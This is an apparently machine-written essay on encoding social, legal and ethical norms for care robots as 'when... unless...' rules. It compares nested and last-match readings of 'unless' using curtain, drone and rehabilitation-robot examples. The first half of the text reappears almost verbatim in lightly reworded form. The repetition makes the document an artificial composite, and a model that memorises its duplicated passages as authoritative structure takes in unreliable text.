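# Encoding normative rules for robots as context-dependent constraints

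## What a normative rule for a robot contains

A normative rule for a robot specifies what the robot must or must not do in a given kind of situation, for social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural reasons. Such rules matter most in homes, hospitals and care homes, where a robot can do its job correctly and still treat someone badly. Much recent research uses a single format for them, the SLEEC rule, named after the initials of those five kinds of reason. It has the form "when this happens, do that, unless...".

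The standard example comes from Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*. They imagine a robot that helps a person get dressed at home and can also work the curtains. Slightly shortened, their rule is this:

- When the user asks the robot to open the curtains, it opens them,
- unless the user is undressed, in which case it leaves them shut and explains why,
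- unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them after all.

The user's request is the *trigger*, the event that makes the rule apply. A trigger can also include a condition. For example, another draft rule for the same robot requires it to call for help by video when the user is distressed and fully dressed. The *obligation* is what the rule requires, here opening the curtains. Each "unless" part is an *exception clause* (also called a "hedge clause" or "defeater" in the literature), which cancels or replaces the obligation. Whether an exception applies depends on the *context*, the facts about people, surroundings and robot as the robot represents them at that moment. The *active clause* is the one part of the rule, default or exception, whose obligation applies in the current context.

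Suppose the user is dressed and calm. The default is active, and the robot opens the curtains. An hour later the user has just got out of the bath and makes the same request. The first exception is now active, so the robot refuses and explains why. If the refusal leaves the user highly distressed, the second exception takes over and the robot opens the curtains. If the user is highly distressed but dressed, the robot opens the curtains whether the default or the second exception is active. *Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems* (Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the rule in which the second exception also obliges the robot to warn the user. Whether the robot must warn a user who is distressed but dressed therefore depends on the exact meaning given to "unless".

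Other rules in this format have parts that the curtain rule lacks, such as a deadline. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a home-care robot that must tell its user about a scheduled meal within ten minutes of mealtime, unless the user is busy, in which case it reminds them later. The paper's notation also separates *events*, which happen at an instant (such as mealtime arriving), from *measures*, which the robot can look up whenever it needs them (such as whether the user is busy). An obligation may be a prohibition, such as not calling emergency support for some minutes after a fall if the user does not agree to the call. An exception may also have no substitute action, in which case the rule does not apply. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026)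 adds an optional scope, which limits a rule to a place, such as a hospital or restaurant, or to a time, such as night.

### Earlier norms for robots

Roboticists were tying norms to situations well before this format existed. In the late 2000s, Ronald Arkin and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a prototype "ethical governor" for armed military robots. It sat between the software that chose an action and the hardware that carried it out, and it held a list of prohibitions from the laws of war, along with prohibitions and obligations from a mission's rules of engagement. A lethal action could go ahead only if no active prohibition applied, at least one obligation did, and the governor could find a way of acting that kept collateral damage acceptable. Each constraint paired a logical formula for the machine with a plain-language description for the operator, and people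 could turn it on or off for a particular mission. In an interview with Robohub, Arkin said he believed the architecture would carry over to service robots, and mentioned a version his group had already developed for health care.

The governor's constraints applied to one kind of robot doing one kind of thing. *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2018) aims for norms that can be reused across settings. It borrows the idea of an *institution* from the social sciences and defines it as a set of roles, actions, artifacts and norms. In its football example, the norm "a goalkeeper must defend its own goal" mentions no particular player or goal. To use the norm, someone has to supply a *grounding*, which connects the abstract terms to a concrete scene. For children in a meadow, Tom is the goalkeeper and two trees are the goalposts. A robot tournament uses the same institution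 with a different grounding. Once grounded, the norms constrain a robot's plans by allowing some courses of events and ruling out others.

Tomic and colleagues' framework already separates a norm from its application to a scene, as SLEEC research requires, but it handles context differently. In their football example, a player's obligations depend on their role and the game being played. The norm has a qualifier such as "must", "must not" or "before", but no dedicated place for exceptions. The SLEEC curtain rule includes its exceptions, and the facts that trigger them can change while the robot is crossing the room.

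### From a principle to a rule

Townsend and colleagues begin with principles such as privacy and propose a five-stage method for turning them into rules a robot could apply, such as the curtain rule. Users, carers, lawyers, ethicists, developers and other stakeholders carry out the method.

Townsend and colleagues first collect the relevant principles. They start with the moral philosopher W. D. Ross's list (fidelity, reparation, gratitude, non-maleficence, benevolence, self-improvement and justice) and add principles from human-rights instruments, professional codes and cultural sources. They deliberately leave the list unranked. For the dressing robot, the important principles are benefiting the user, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and protecting privacy.

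In the second stage, the stakeholders relate the principles to the robot. A principle like autonomy is too abstract to determine what a robot should do with the curtains, so they look for a *proxy*, something concrete enough to act on that stands in for the principle. Obtaining consent is one proxy for autonomy, and letting the user give instructions is another. Roboticists meanwhile list what the robot can do, since a rule about facial expressions is useless for a robot that cannot read them. The hardware also affects which concerns arise. An infrared motion sensor raises few privacy problems, while a camera doing the same job raises more. The stakeholders then match proxies to capabilities. This robot can recognise speech and move the curtains, and following instructions respects autonomy, so a first draft of the rule is that the robot should open the curtains when the user tells it to.

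In the third stage, the stakeholders look for ways the draft could harm one of the principles. For example, opening the curtains in front of someone who is half dressed could clearly harm their privacy, so the stakeholders keep the draft but record privacy as a concern. They also consider legal duties at this stage. If the robot will use emotion recognition to detect distress, for instance, the law may require someone to tell the user about it.

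The fourth stage deals with the conflict between the two principles. Autonomy favours opening the curtains and privacy favours leaving them shut, so the stakeholders have to judge which matters more in this context. In the worked example they decide that privacy does, so the rule gets its first exception.

In the fifth stage, the stakeholders review the amended rule again. They rate the severity of its effect on each principle as high, moderate or low, and look for problems the amendment has caused. They find that a refusal could seriously harm the user by leaving them highly distressed, which is why the rule has a second exception. The reviews stop when another round would add no real confidence. This is a practical stopping point and doesn't prove that the list of exceptions is complete.

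Townsend and colleagues call this a proof of concept. The curtain rule is an illustration on paper, so it is not evidence that a real panel of carers and users would arrive at the same text. One could object that a person who is both undressed and highly distressed might be exactly the person whose privacy most needs protecting, even against their own request. The method cannot show that such an objection is wrong. Townsend and colleagues claim only that the process makes the result legitimate, and they say discussion may sharpen a disagreement instead of ending it. They are also clear that people weigh privacy against distress before the robot goes to work. The robot only checks which clause is active and does what that clause requires.

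Calinescu and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the 2022 method, have since made it one stage of a longer process that runs from listing capabilities to verifying the finished system. They say developers should stop if the stakeholders cannot find a stable combination of capabilities and rules, because nobody can currently build the robot people want.

### Specification and defeasibility

Philosophers call the move from principle to rule *specification*. Henry Richardson introduced the term, and it caught on in medical ethics because the alternatives looked poor. General principles are too vague to yield answers by deduction, and weighing them against each other by intuition is hard to justify to anyone who weighs them differently. Furlan (2024), in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, sets out Richardson's three conditions for one norm to specify another:

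1. Treat both norms as exceptionless. Whatever satisfies the narrower norm must then also satisfy the broader one.
2. The narrower norm must add real content, such as when, where, how, by whom or to whom. Rearranging the logic or carving out an exception is not enough.
3. The added content must be relevant to the broader norm.

In Furlan's medical example, "respect autonomy" becomes a norm about following the advance directives of patients who have lost competence since writing them. Similarly, Townsend and colleagues derive from the single norm of dignity in care actions as different as addressing the user as "Professor" or "Rabbi", keeping sensitive information confidential, letting the user make their own tea, and helping with religious vestments.

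"Keep the curtains shut while the user is undressed" seems a fair specification of privacy, since it fixes when and how to protect it. But the whole curtain rule is not a specification, in Richardson's sense, of the draft it grew out of. It fails the first condition because a robot that leaves the curtains shut for an undressed user obeys the final rule but breaks the draft. It fails the second because the stakeholders added an exception. Specification explains how a principle leads to a rule about curtains, but explaining the "unless" clauses requires a second idea.

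A rule is *defeasible* if it holds by default but further facts can defeat it. Ross thought of moral duties in this way. In his example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* retells, a promise gives you a duty to keep it, but the duty to prevent a serious accident can override that duty. In ordinary deductive logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when you add more. With defeasible rules it may not, and logicians call such reasoning *non-monotonic*. For example, the robot may conclude from "the user asked" that it should open the curtains. If we add "the user is undressed", it has to withdraw that conclusion, and if we then add "the user is highly distressed", the conclusion holds again.

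For Ross, an overridden duty keeps its force as a reason, which is why you owe an apology for breaking a promise even when another duty outweighed it. An exception clause in a robot's rule does not preserve that force, because it replaces one obligation with another. If a refusal is still to respect the user's autonomy in some way, someone has to write that into the rule. Requiring the robot to explain why the curtains are staying shut is a rough way of doing this.

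Furlan's more basic objection is that you must decide which of two conflicting principles should give way before you can specify them so that they no longer conflict. That decision looks very much like the intuitive weighing that specification was meant to replace. I think the objection holds for the curtain rule.

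## What a normative rule for a robot contains

A normative rule for a robot states what the robot must or must not do in a given kind of situation, for social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural reasons. Such rules matter most in homes, hospitals and care homes, where a robot can do its job correctly and still treat someone badly. Much recent research uses the same format, the SLEEC rule, named after the initials of those five kinds of reason. It has the form "when this happens, do that, unless...".

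The standard example comes from Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*. They imagine a robot that helps a person get dressed at home and can also work the curtains. Slightly shortened, their rule is this:

- When the user asks the robot to open the curtains, it opens them,
- unless the user is undressed, in which case it leaves them shut and explains why,
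- unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them after all.

The *trigger* is the event that makes the rule relevant, here the user's request. A trigger can also include a condition. For example, another draft rule for the same robot has it call for help by video when the user is distressed and fully dressed. The *obligation* is what the rule requires, here opening the curtains. Each "unless" part is an *exception clause* (also called a "hedge clause" or "defeater" in the literature), which cancels the obligation or replaces it with another. Whether an exception applies depends on the *context*, which is the facts about the people, the surroundings and the robot as the robot represents them at that moment. The *active clause* is the one part of the rule, default or exception, whose obligation applies in the present context.

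Suppose the user is dressed and calm and asks the robot to open the curtains. The default is active, so the robot opens them. An hour later the user has just got out of the bath and makes the same request. Now the first exception is active, and the robot refuses and explains. If the refusal leaves the user highly distressed, the second exception takes over and the robot opens the curtains. If the user is highly distressed but dressed, the curtains open under either the default or the second exception. In the version of the rule in *Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems* (Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026), the second exception also obliges the robot to warn the user, so it matters which clause is active. That depends on the exact meaning of "unless".

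Other rules in this format have parts that the curtain rule lacks, such as a deadline. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a home-care robot that must tell its user about a scheduled meal within ten minutes of mealtime, unless the user is busy, in which case it reminds them later. The paper's notation separates *events*, which happen at an instant, such as the arrival of mealtime, from *measures*, which the robot can look up whenever it needs them, such as whether the user is busy. An obligation may be a prohibition, such as not calling emergency support for some minutes after a fall if the user does not agree to the call. If an exception has no substitute action, the rule does not apply when that exception holds. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*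 (2026) adds an optional scope, which limits a rule to a place, such as a hospital or a restaurant, or to a time, such as night.

### Earlier norms for robots

Roboticists were tying norms to situations well before this format existed. In the late 2000s, Ronald Arkin and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a prototype "ethical governor" for armed military robots. It sat between the software that chose an action and the hardware that carried it out. Its constraints included prohibitions from the laws of war, and prohibitions and obligations from a mission's rules of engagement. The governor allowed a lethal action only if no active prohibition applied, at least one obligation did, and it could find a way of acting that kept collateral damage acceptable. Each constraint paired a logical formula for the machine with a plain-language description for the operator, and people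 could turn it on or off for a particular mission. Arkin told Robohub that he believed the architecture would carry over to service robots, and mentioned a version his group had already developed for health care.

The governor's constraints applied to one kind of robot doing one kind of task. Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018), in *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, wanted norms that could be used in different settings. They borrowed the idea of an *institution* from the social sciences and defined it as a set of roles, actions, artifacts and norms. In their example, football, the norm "A goalkeeper must defend its own goal" mentions no particular player or goal. To use the norm, someone has to supply a *grounding*, which connects the abstract terms to a concrete scene. For children in a meadow, Tom is the goalkeeper and two trees are the goalposts; for a robot tournament, the same institution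 gets a different grounding. The norms then constrain a robot's plans by ruling out some courses of events and allowing others.

This framework already separates a norm from its application to a scene, a separation SLEEC research depends on, but it handles context differently. In the football example, a norm binds a player because of their role and the game in progress. The norm has a qualifier such as "must", "must not" or "before", but no dedicated place for an exception. The curtain rule includes its exceptions, and the facts that trigger them can change while the robot is crossing the room.

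### From a principle to a rule

Townsend and colleagues propose a five-stage method for turning principles such as privacy into rules a robot could apply, like the curtain rule. Users, carers, lawyers, ethicists, developers and other stakeholders carry out the stages.

Townsend and colleagues first collect the relevant principles. They start with the moral philosopher W. D. Ross's list (fidelity, reparation, gratitude, non-maleficence, benevolence, self-improvement and justice) and add principles from human-rights instruments, professional codes and cultural sources. They deliberately leave the list unranked. For the dressing robot, the important principles are benefiting the user, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and protecting privacy.

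The second stage relates the principles to what the robot can do. A principle like autonomy is too abstract to act on directly, so the stakeholders look for a *proxy*, something concrete that stands in for the principle. Obtaining consent is one proxy for autonomy, and letting the user give instructions is another. Meanwhile, roboticists list the robot's capabilities, since a rule about facial expressions is useless for a robot that cannot read them. The hardware also affects which concerns come up. An infrared motion sensor raises few privacy problems, while a camera doing the same job raises more. The stakeholders then match proxies to capabilities. This robot can recognise speech and move the curtains, and following instructions respects autonomy, so a first draft of the rule is that the robot opens the curtains when the user tells it to.

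In the third stage, the stakeholders look for ways the draft could harm one of the principles. Opening the curtains in front of someone who is half dressed could clearly harm privacy, so they keep the draft but record privacy as a concern. They also consider legal duties at this stage. For instance, if the robot is to detect distress by emotion recognition, the law may require someone to tell the user about it.

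The fourth stage resolves this conflict. Opening the curtains would respect autonomy, but leaving them shut would protect privacy. The stakeholders have to judge which principle matters more in this context. In the worked example, privacy takes priority, so the rule gets its first exception.

In the fifth stage, the stakeholders review the amended rule again. They rate the severity of its effect on each principle as high, moderate or low, and look for problems the amendment has caused. They find that a refusal could leave the user highly distressed, which is a serious harm, so the rule gets a second exception. The rounds stop when another one would add no real confidence. This is a practical stopping point and doesn't prove that the list of exceptions is complete.

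Townsend and colleagues call their work a proof of concept. The curtain rule is an illustration on paper, so it is no evidence that a real panel of carers and users would arrive at the same text. One could easily disagree with the rule, since a person who is both undressed and highly distressed might be the person whose privacy most needs protecting, even from their own request. The method offers no way to show that such an objection is wrong. Townsend and colleagues claim only that the process makes the result legitimate, and they accept that discussion may sharpen a disagreement instead of ending it. Under their method, people weigh privacy against distress before the robot goes to work, and the robot only checks which clause is active and does what that clause requires.

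Calinescu and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the 2022 method, have since made it one stage of a longer process that runs from listing capabilities to verifying the finished system. They say developers should stop if the stakeholders cannot find a stable combination of capabilities and rules, because nobody can currently build the robot that people want.

### Specification and defeasibility

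Philosophers call the move from principle to rule *specification*. Henry Richardson introduced the term, and it caught on in medical ethics because the alternatives looked poor. General principles are too vague to yield answers by deduction, and weighing them against each other by intuition is hard to justify to anyone who weighs them differently. Furlan (2024), in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, sets out Richardson's three conditions for one norm to specify another:

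1. Treat both norms as exceptionless. Whatever satisfies the narrower norm must then also satisfy the broader one.
2. The narrower norm must add real content, such as when, where, how, by whom or to whom. Rearranging the logic or carving out an exception is not enough.
3. The added content must be relevant to the broader norm.

In Furlan's medical example, "respect autonomy" becomes a norm to follow the advance directives of patients who were competent when they wrote them but no longer are. Townsend and colleagues similarly derive a range of actions from the single norm of dignity in care, including addressing the user as "Professor" or "Rabbi", keeping sensitive information confidential, letting the user make their own tea, and helping with religious vestments.

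"Keep the curtains shut while the user is undressed" looks like a fair specification of privacy, since it fixes when and by what means to protect it. But the whole curtain rule is not a specification, in Richardson's sense, of the draft it grew out of. It fails the first condition because a robot that leaves the curtains shut for an undressed user obeys the final rule and breaks the draft. It fails the second because the stakeholders added an exception. Specification explains how a principle can lead to a rule about curtains, but explaining the "unless" clauses requires a second idea.

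A rule is *defeasible* if it holds by default but further facts can defeat it. Ross thought of moral duties in this way. In his example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning*, you have a duty to keep a promise, but the duty to prevent a serious accident can override it. In ordinary deductive logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when you add more. Logicians call reasoning *non-monotonic* when added premises can undo a conclusion, as they can with defeasible rules. If a robot knows only that the user asked it to open the curtains, it may conclude that it should. If it learns that the user is undressed, it has to withdraw that conclusion, and if it then learns that the user is highly distressed, the conclusion holds again.

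For Ross, an overridden duty still counts as a reason, so you may owe an apology for a broken promise. An exception clause loses this because it just replaces one obligation with another. If the user's autonomy is to count at all once the robot refuses a request, someone has to write that into the rules. The duty to explain why the curtains are staying shut does roughly this.

Furlan also reports a more basic objection. To specify two conflicting principles so that they no longer conflict, you must already have decided which should give way, and that decision looks very much like the intuitive weighing Richardson wanted to avoid. The curtain rule is open to this objection, since the fourth stage of the method is a weighing. But the method has several people with different stakes do the weighing together and leave a written result that others can dispute.

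### Principle, wording, formula, constraint

Someone who says that a robot "has a privacy rule" could mean any of four things.

| | In the curtain example | Who or what uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Respect the user's privacy | People deciding what matters, in any domain |
| Rule in words | Open on request, unless the user is undressed, unless... | Stakeholders, who can read it and argue about it |
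| Formal rule | when CurtainRequest then OpenCurtains, unless undressed then (KeepShut and Explain), unless... | Programmers and analysis tools |
| Constraint in a running robot | Software that holds back the command to the curtain motor while an exception forbids opening | The robot, during its task |

Each step down the table requires a decision that the row above does not settle. Stakeholders make the first when they choose the exceptions. Translating the words into a formula then requires deciding what "unless" means. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) replaces the word, which it considers ambiguous, with an if-then-else structure. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), Nicolas Troquard and colleagues treat the translation into a formula as a kind of compilation, with classical logic and logic programming as the target languages.

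To apply a formula, a robot needs a way to determine whether "undressed" is currently true and a way to stop the motor. Calinescu and colleagues use the term "guardrails" for software that monitors a robot's perceptions and decisions and restricts its actions when a rule applies. Putting rules into operation has received the least attention. Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Operationalising Normative Rules in Autonomous Robotic Systems through Context-Oriented Programming* that earlier work stopped at writing or verifying rules and did not settle how to do this without changing their meaning.

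### Verification and validation

When a rule exists in several versions, two kinds of error are possible. *Verification* checks whether a system satisfies its formal rules, and *validation* checks whether those rules express what people intended.

Verification compares two precisely defined objects, so software can do much of it. Calinescu and colleagues describe a home-care robot that must call emergency support within four minutes of finding its user on the floor, unless the user does not agree to the call. In one candidate design, the engineers had accidentally prioritized finishing the current task. The verification tool showed them what to repair by producing a sequence of events that breaks the rule: the robot is fetching ingredients when the user falls, it takes three minutes to abandon the errand, and the call goes out after five.

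Validation can't compare the rules with a second formula, because what people intended exists only in their heads and conversations. Calinescu and colleagues use software to search a rule set for conflicts and redundancies before anyone builds the robot, but a rule set with neither can still be wrong. For example, Townsend and colleagues mention a further exception to the curtain rule, which lets the robot open the curtains at night when the lights are off, because doing so would not expose the user. If a team forgets this exception, their robot will refuse to open the curtains in a dark bedroom and still pass verification. Someone will notice the mistake only if they remember that the rule was meant to stop people looking in.

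## Two formal meanings of "unless"

Before anyone can verify a robot against its rules, the rules need a *semantics*, an exact statement of what each one requires in every possible situation. Researchers have published two for SLEEC rules, which disagree about rules with more than one exception. A group around the Gran Sasso Science Institute uses the *nested reading*, in which an exception counts only if the conditions of all earlier exceptions also hold. A group at the University of York uses the *last-match reading*, in which the rule's requirement comes from the last exception whose condition holds, even if the conditions of earlier exceptions do not.

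### A single "unless"

Nicolas Troquard and colleagues, who worked out the nested reading in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, begin with a rule that has one exception, "the robot opens the curtains unless the user is undressed." Many people take this to mean both that the robot opens the curtains if the user is not undressed and that it doesn't if the user is undressed. Together, the two claims make "unless" an *exclusive or*, meaning that exactly one of "the robot opens the curtains" and "the user is undressed" is true. Troquard and colleagues accept the first claim but reject the second.

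Their argument relies on a test from the philosopher Paul Grice. Speakers often suggest things that their words do not strictly mean, and they can cancel such a suggestion without contradicting themselves. "Ana is in Florence unless she is in Rome" seems to support the exclusive or only because we know that nobody can be in two cities at once. A better test is "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome", which suggests that Ana will miss the meeting if she is in Rome. The speaker can add without contradiction that she might still join remotely from there, so the suggestion is not part of the sentence's meaning. The curtain rule contains the same kind of cancellation, since its second exception has the robot open the curtains for an undressed user after all.

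The remaining definition, from the logician W. V. O. Quine, is that "A unless B" means "if not B, then A". This is logically equivalent to "A or B", where both may be true. "A unless B" is therefore equivalent to "B unless A", which Troquard and colleagues admit may look surprising.

Linguists have not settled what "unless" means. The main view opposed to the one Troquard and colleagues adopt goes back to von Fintel's *Exceptive Conditionals* (1991) and treats "unless" as introducing an exception in a stronger sense. On this view, as Nadathur and Lassiter explain in *Unless*, "every student succeeds unless they goof off" makes two claims, that all the students who don't goof off succeed and that none of those who goof off succeed. Vostrikova's *On the similarity between unless and only-if-not* likewise builds the meaning of "unless" from the same components as "only if not". However, in *Unless,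 exceptives, and the pragmatics of conditionals*, Nadathur and Lassiter compared "unless" with "if not" experimentally, in sentences with "every" and "no", and concluded that the second claim is not part of the word's meaning. This gives some experimental support to the reading Troquard and colleagues adopt.

The dispute matters mainly when an exception names no substitute action, because a rule with a substitute states what to do in both cases. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) discusses a rule that the robot must open the curtains on request unless the user is underdressed. Their tool turns the exception into an extra condition on the trigger, so the robot must open the curtains when the user asks and is not underdressed. If the user is underdressed, the rule requires nothing, and a robot that opens the curtains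 anyway has not broken it, though it would have if "unless" were read as an exclusive or. Under the tool's encoding, a prohibition has to be written explicitly, and Feng and colleagues use this rule as an example of one that fails to prevent a privacy violation.

### The nested reading

SLEEC rules usually have the longer form "A unless B, in which case C". Troquard and colleagues define this as the conjunction of "if not B, then A" and "if B, then C". In this form, swapping A and B changes the meaning, because B determines whether A or C applies.

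A rule with several exceptions raises a further question, which is what the second "unless" is an exception to. Write C₀ for the trigger, O₀ for the default obligation, C₁ and O₁ for the condition and obligation of the first exception, and so on. Troquard and colleagues put each exception inside the one before it:

if C₀ then (O₀ unless C₁, in which case (O₁ unless C₂, in which case O₂))

The definition can then do its work from the outside in. Suppose C₀ holds. The outer "unless" gives O₀ if C₁ is false, and the inner bracket if C₁ is true. The inner "unless" gives O₁ if C₂ is false and O₂ if C₂ is true. Since "if p, then if q, then r" is equivalent to "if p and q, then r", the conditions can be collected at the front:

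- if C₀ and not C₁, then O₀
- if C₀ and C₁ and not C₂, then O₁
- if C₀ and C₁ and C₂, then O₂

The pattern is the same for any number of exceptions. Obligation Oᵢ applies when C₀ to Cᵢ all hold and Cᵢ₊₁ does not, and the last obligation applies when every condition holds. A program can check the exceptions in order and stop at the first one whose condition fails.

Under the curtain rule, therefore, the default applies when a user is dressed but highly distressed. The condition of the first exception is not met, so the distress makes no difference.

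*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* criticises the use of Quine's definition here because "p or q or r" is not equivalent to "(p or q) and (p or r)". If p is an obligation and q and r are exceptions to it, either exception alone lifts the obligation in the first formula, but the second formula requires both. The criticism is fair for a string of bare "unless" clauses, but Troquard and colleagues avoid the problem by defining the longer phrase and fixing the brackets. The paper's proposed replacement gives the same result as their definition in the curtains example: if the user is dressed, the robot opens the curtains; otherwise, if the user is not highly distressed, it keeps them shut; otherwise, it opens them.

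The paper's general template turns "when c₀ then a₀ unless c₁ in which case a₁" into "if c₀ then a₀, else if c₁ then a₁". This works in the curtain example because c₀ is "the user is dressed", the opposite of the exception's condition. But someone who entered the trigger as c₀ and the exception as c₁ would get a robot that always follows the default when asked, and checks the exceptions only when nobody has asked.

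### The last-match reading

The York group's language for SLEEC rules has its own semantics, which Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, explain with a firefighting drone. The drone films a warehouse to look for fires, and its Rule4 covers the moment when the camera starts:

- When the camera starts, the drone sounds an alarm,
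- unless a person is nearby, in which case it flies home,
- unless the temperature is above 35 °C.

The first exception exists because sounding a loud alarm next to someone, probably a firefighter, is antisocial. The second exception specifies no substitute action. Yaman and colleagues treat a temperature that high as a sign of fire, which outweighs concerns about filming a bystander, so the drone may use its camera without restriction.

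Their software translates each rule into tock-CSP, a mathematical notation for processes that interact over time. Rule4 becomes a choice between three processes: one waits for the alarm, one waits for the drone to fly home, and one ends immediately without requiring anything. As soon as the camera starts, the translated rule reads whether a person is nearby and what the temperature is. It tests the last exception first. If the temperature is above 35, it selects the process that requires nothing. Otherwise, it chooses between flying home and sounding the alarm based on whether a person is nearby.

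Suppose the camera starts with nobody nearby and a temperature of 40 degrees. Under York's semantics, the drone doesn't have to do anything. On the nested reading, the first exception fails because nobody is nearby, so the temperature is irrelevant and the drone must sound the alarm.

A 2023 preprint with the same title by Yaman, Cavalcanti and colleagues has the same tests in the same order as the journal version, so the order is not a drafting error. The journal version simplifies the process for an exception with no substitute action, but the drone is equally free in both. The general definition also matches the example, since for any list of exceptions it tests the last one first and moves to the rest only if that one fails.

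The English explanation of Rule4 could support either reading. Yaman and colleagues say the second exception defeats the first, which sounds nested, but they also say that heat frees the drone from restrictions on its camera, which sounds like last-match. Their reason, that fire outweighs a bystander's privacy, does not help to choose between the readings when there is no bystander.

The two readings differ only in where the brackets go. In a footnote, Troquard and colleagues mention another possible bracketing, which groups the default with the first exception before adding the second, and remark that a similar analysis would work for it:

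if C₀ then ((O₀ unless C₁, in which case O₁) unless C₂, in which case O₂)

They do not carry out the analysis, but it is short. The outer "unless" now belongs to C₂, which gives the last-match reading. If C₂ holds, O₂ applies, whatever the value of C₁. If C₂ is false, the inner bracket gives O₁ or O₀, depending on C₁.

York's language can also express the nested reading, because rule writers can use curly brackets to show what an exception applies to. If Rule4 ended "unless personNearby then {GoHome unless temperature > 35}", the temperature would matter only when someone was nearby. Without the brackets, the grammar that Yaman and colleagues published in 2023 permits both groupings. Programmers call this the "dangling else" problem, where it is unclear which "if" an "else" belongs to. The worked examples resolve the ambiguity by treating the exceptions as a flat list.

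For a rule with two exceptions whose trigger has occurred, there are four possible contexts:

| C₁ holds | C₂ holds | Nested reading | Last-match reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | O₀ | O₀ |
| yes | no | O₁ | O₁ |
| no | yes | **O₀** | **O₂** |
| yes | yes | O₂ | O₂ |

The two readings agree whenever the exceptions whose conditions hold form an unbroken run starting with the first. When a rule has only one exception, they always agree, so Feng and colleagues' curtain example does not distinguish them. With three exceptions, the readings select different clauses in four of the eight combinations of conditions, and with four exceptions, in eleven of sixteen. Some of those combinations may never occur in practice, and different clauses may still require the same action, as the default and second exception do in the original curtain rule.

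The lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists who helped design York's language strongly preferred "unless" to alternatives such as if-then-else, partly because it made rules with several exceptions easier to read. The two readings of "unless" can differ on exactly those rules. The preference that Yaman and colleagues report is not evidence that people and software understood a rule in the same way.

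### Descriptions that do not match the formula

Even researchers who use the nested reading sometimes describe it as if it were last-match. Casadei and colleagues, who use the rules to choose between programmed behaviours, write that the active exception is the last one whose condition holds, but their formula a few lines later also requires all the earlier conditions to hold.

In Casadei and colleagues' version of the curtain rule, the prose and the formula give different results when the user is dressed but highly distressed. Under the prose, the second exception is active, so the robot must warn the user. Under the formula, no exception is active, so the robot just opens the curtains. Casadei and colleagues presumably intend the formula, since they cite Troquard and colleagues for their semantics.

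*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* has a milder form of the same problem. It describes the exceptions as evaluated from the top down, with the last taking priority. It then explains what happens when only the first exception's condition holds and when both hold, but not when only the second holds. The code is unambiguous because each branch lists all the earlier conditions. A programmer who worked from the description alone could easily implement the other reading in the enforcer, the program that imposes the rules on the robot.

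### Trying both readings on a rehabilitation robot

The robot in *Runtime Enforcement* helps people with diabetes to exercise and keep to a diet in a rehabilitation centre. Its rule S2 applies during training:

- When the patient is not exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute,
- unless the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, in which case it encourages them,
- unless it has already encouraged them, in which case it asks for their input on its screen,
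- unless the exercises have caused a physical problem, in which case it tells them that the session is suspended and alerts the nurse.

Imagine a patient who has done every repetition but hurt their knee in the process. On the nested reading, the first exception fails because the patient did enough repetitions, so the robot shows them the next exercise. On the last-match reading, it suspends the session and alerts the nurse. These are all the contexts in which the readings disagree:

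| Patient's situation | Nested reading | Last-match reading |
|---|---|---|
| All repetitions done, physical problem, encouraged or not | Show next exercise | Suspend session and alert nurse |
| Too few repetitions, not yet encouraged, physical problem | Encourage | Suspend session and alert nurse |
| All repetitions done, already encouraged, no physical problem | Show next exercise | Ask for input |

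The robot's designers deliberately had it try encouragement before checking for a physical problem. They wanted its response to be proportionate, to avoid needless interruptions, and to help it distinguish a brief loss of motivation from a real physical problem. This explains the second row, although it means the robot urges on someone who is hurt. It doesn't explain the first row, where the patient has finished every repetition and so has shown no lack of motivation, yet the robot will not check for a physical problem however bad the knee is.

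The paper assigns severe physical problems to the robot's ordinary mission logic, outside the SLEEC rules. This is sensible for a patient who collapses, since an emergency response should not depend on the fourth part of a rule about encouragement. But a sore knee may not count as severe, and under the nested rule the robot still moves that patient on to the next exercise. The designers' tests could not reveal this problem because the designers worked out the expected obligations from the same semantics that the enforcer used.

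The nested reading works better for some rules, such as the same robot's mealtime rule. By default, the robot delivers the planned meal when the patient is ready. The first exception applies if the patient wants something outside the diet plan, in which case the robot explains why they should keep to the diet and still delivers the planned meal. The second applies if the patient's training results allow a different food or the patient is particularly distressed, and the robot then delivers a different food that the diet permits. On the last-match reading, a patient whose training results allow a different food gets one even if they are happy with the planned meal. The nested reading avoids this because the second exception matters only if the patient has asked for a change.

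Another mealtime rule supports the opposite reading. The robot reminds a patient who is not ready to eat, with exceptions for a patient who is asleep, in REM sleep, or at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar). REM sleep is a kind of sleep, so both readings give the same result for the first two exceptions. But a patient at risk of hypoglycaemia may be awake. In that case, the robot reminds the patient to eat on the nested reading and alerts the nurse on the last-match reading.

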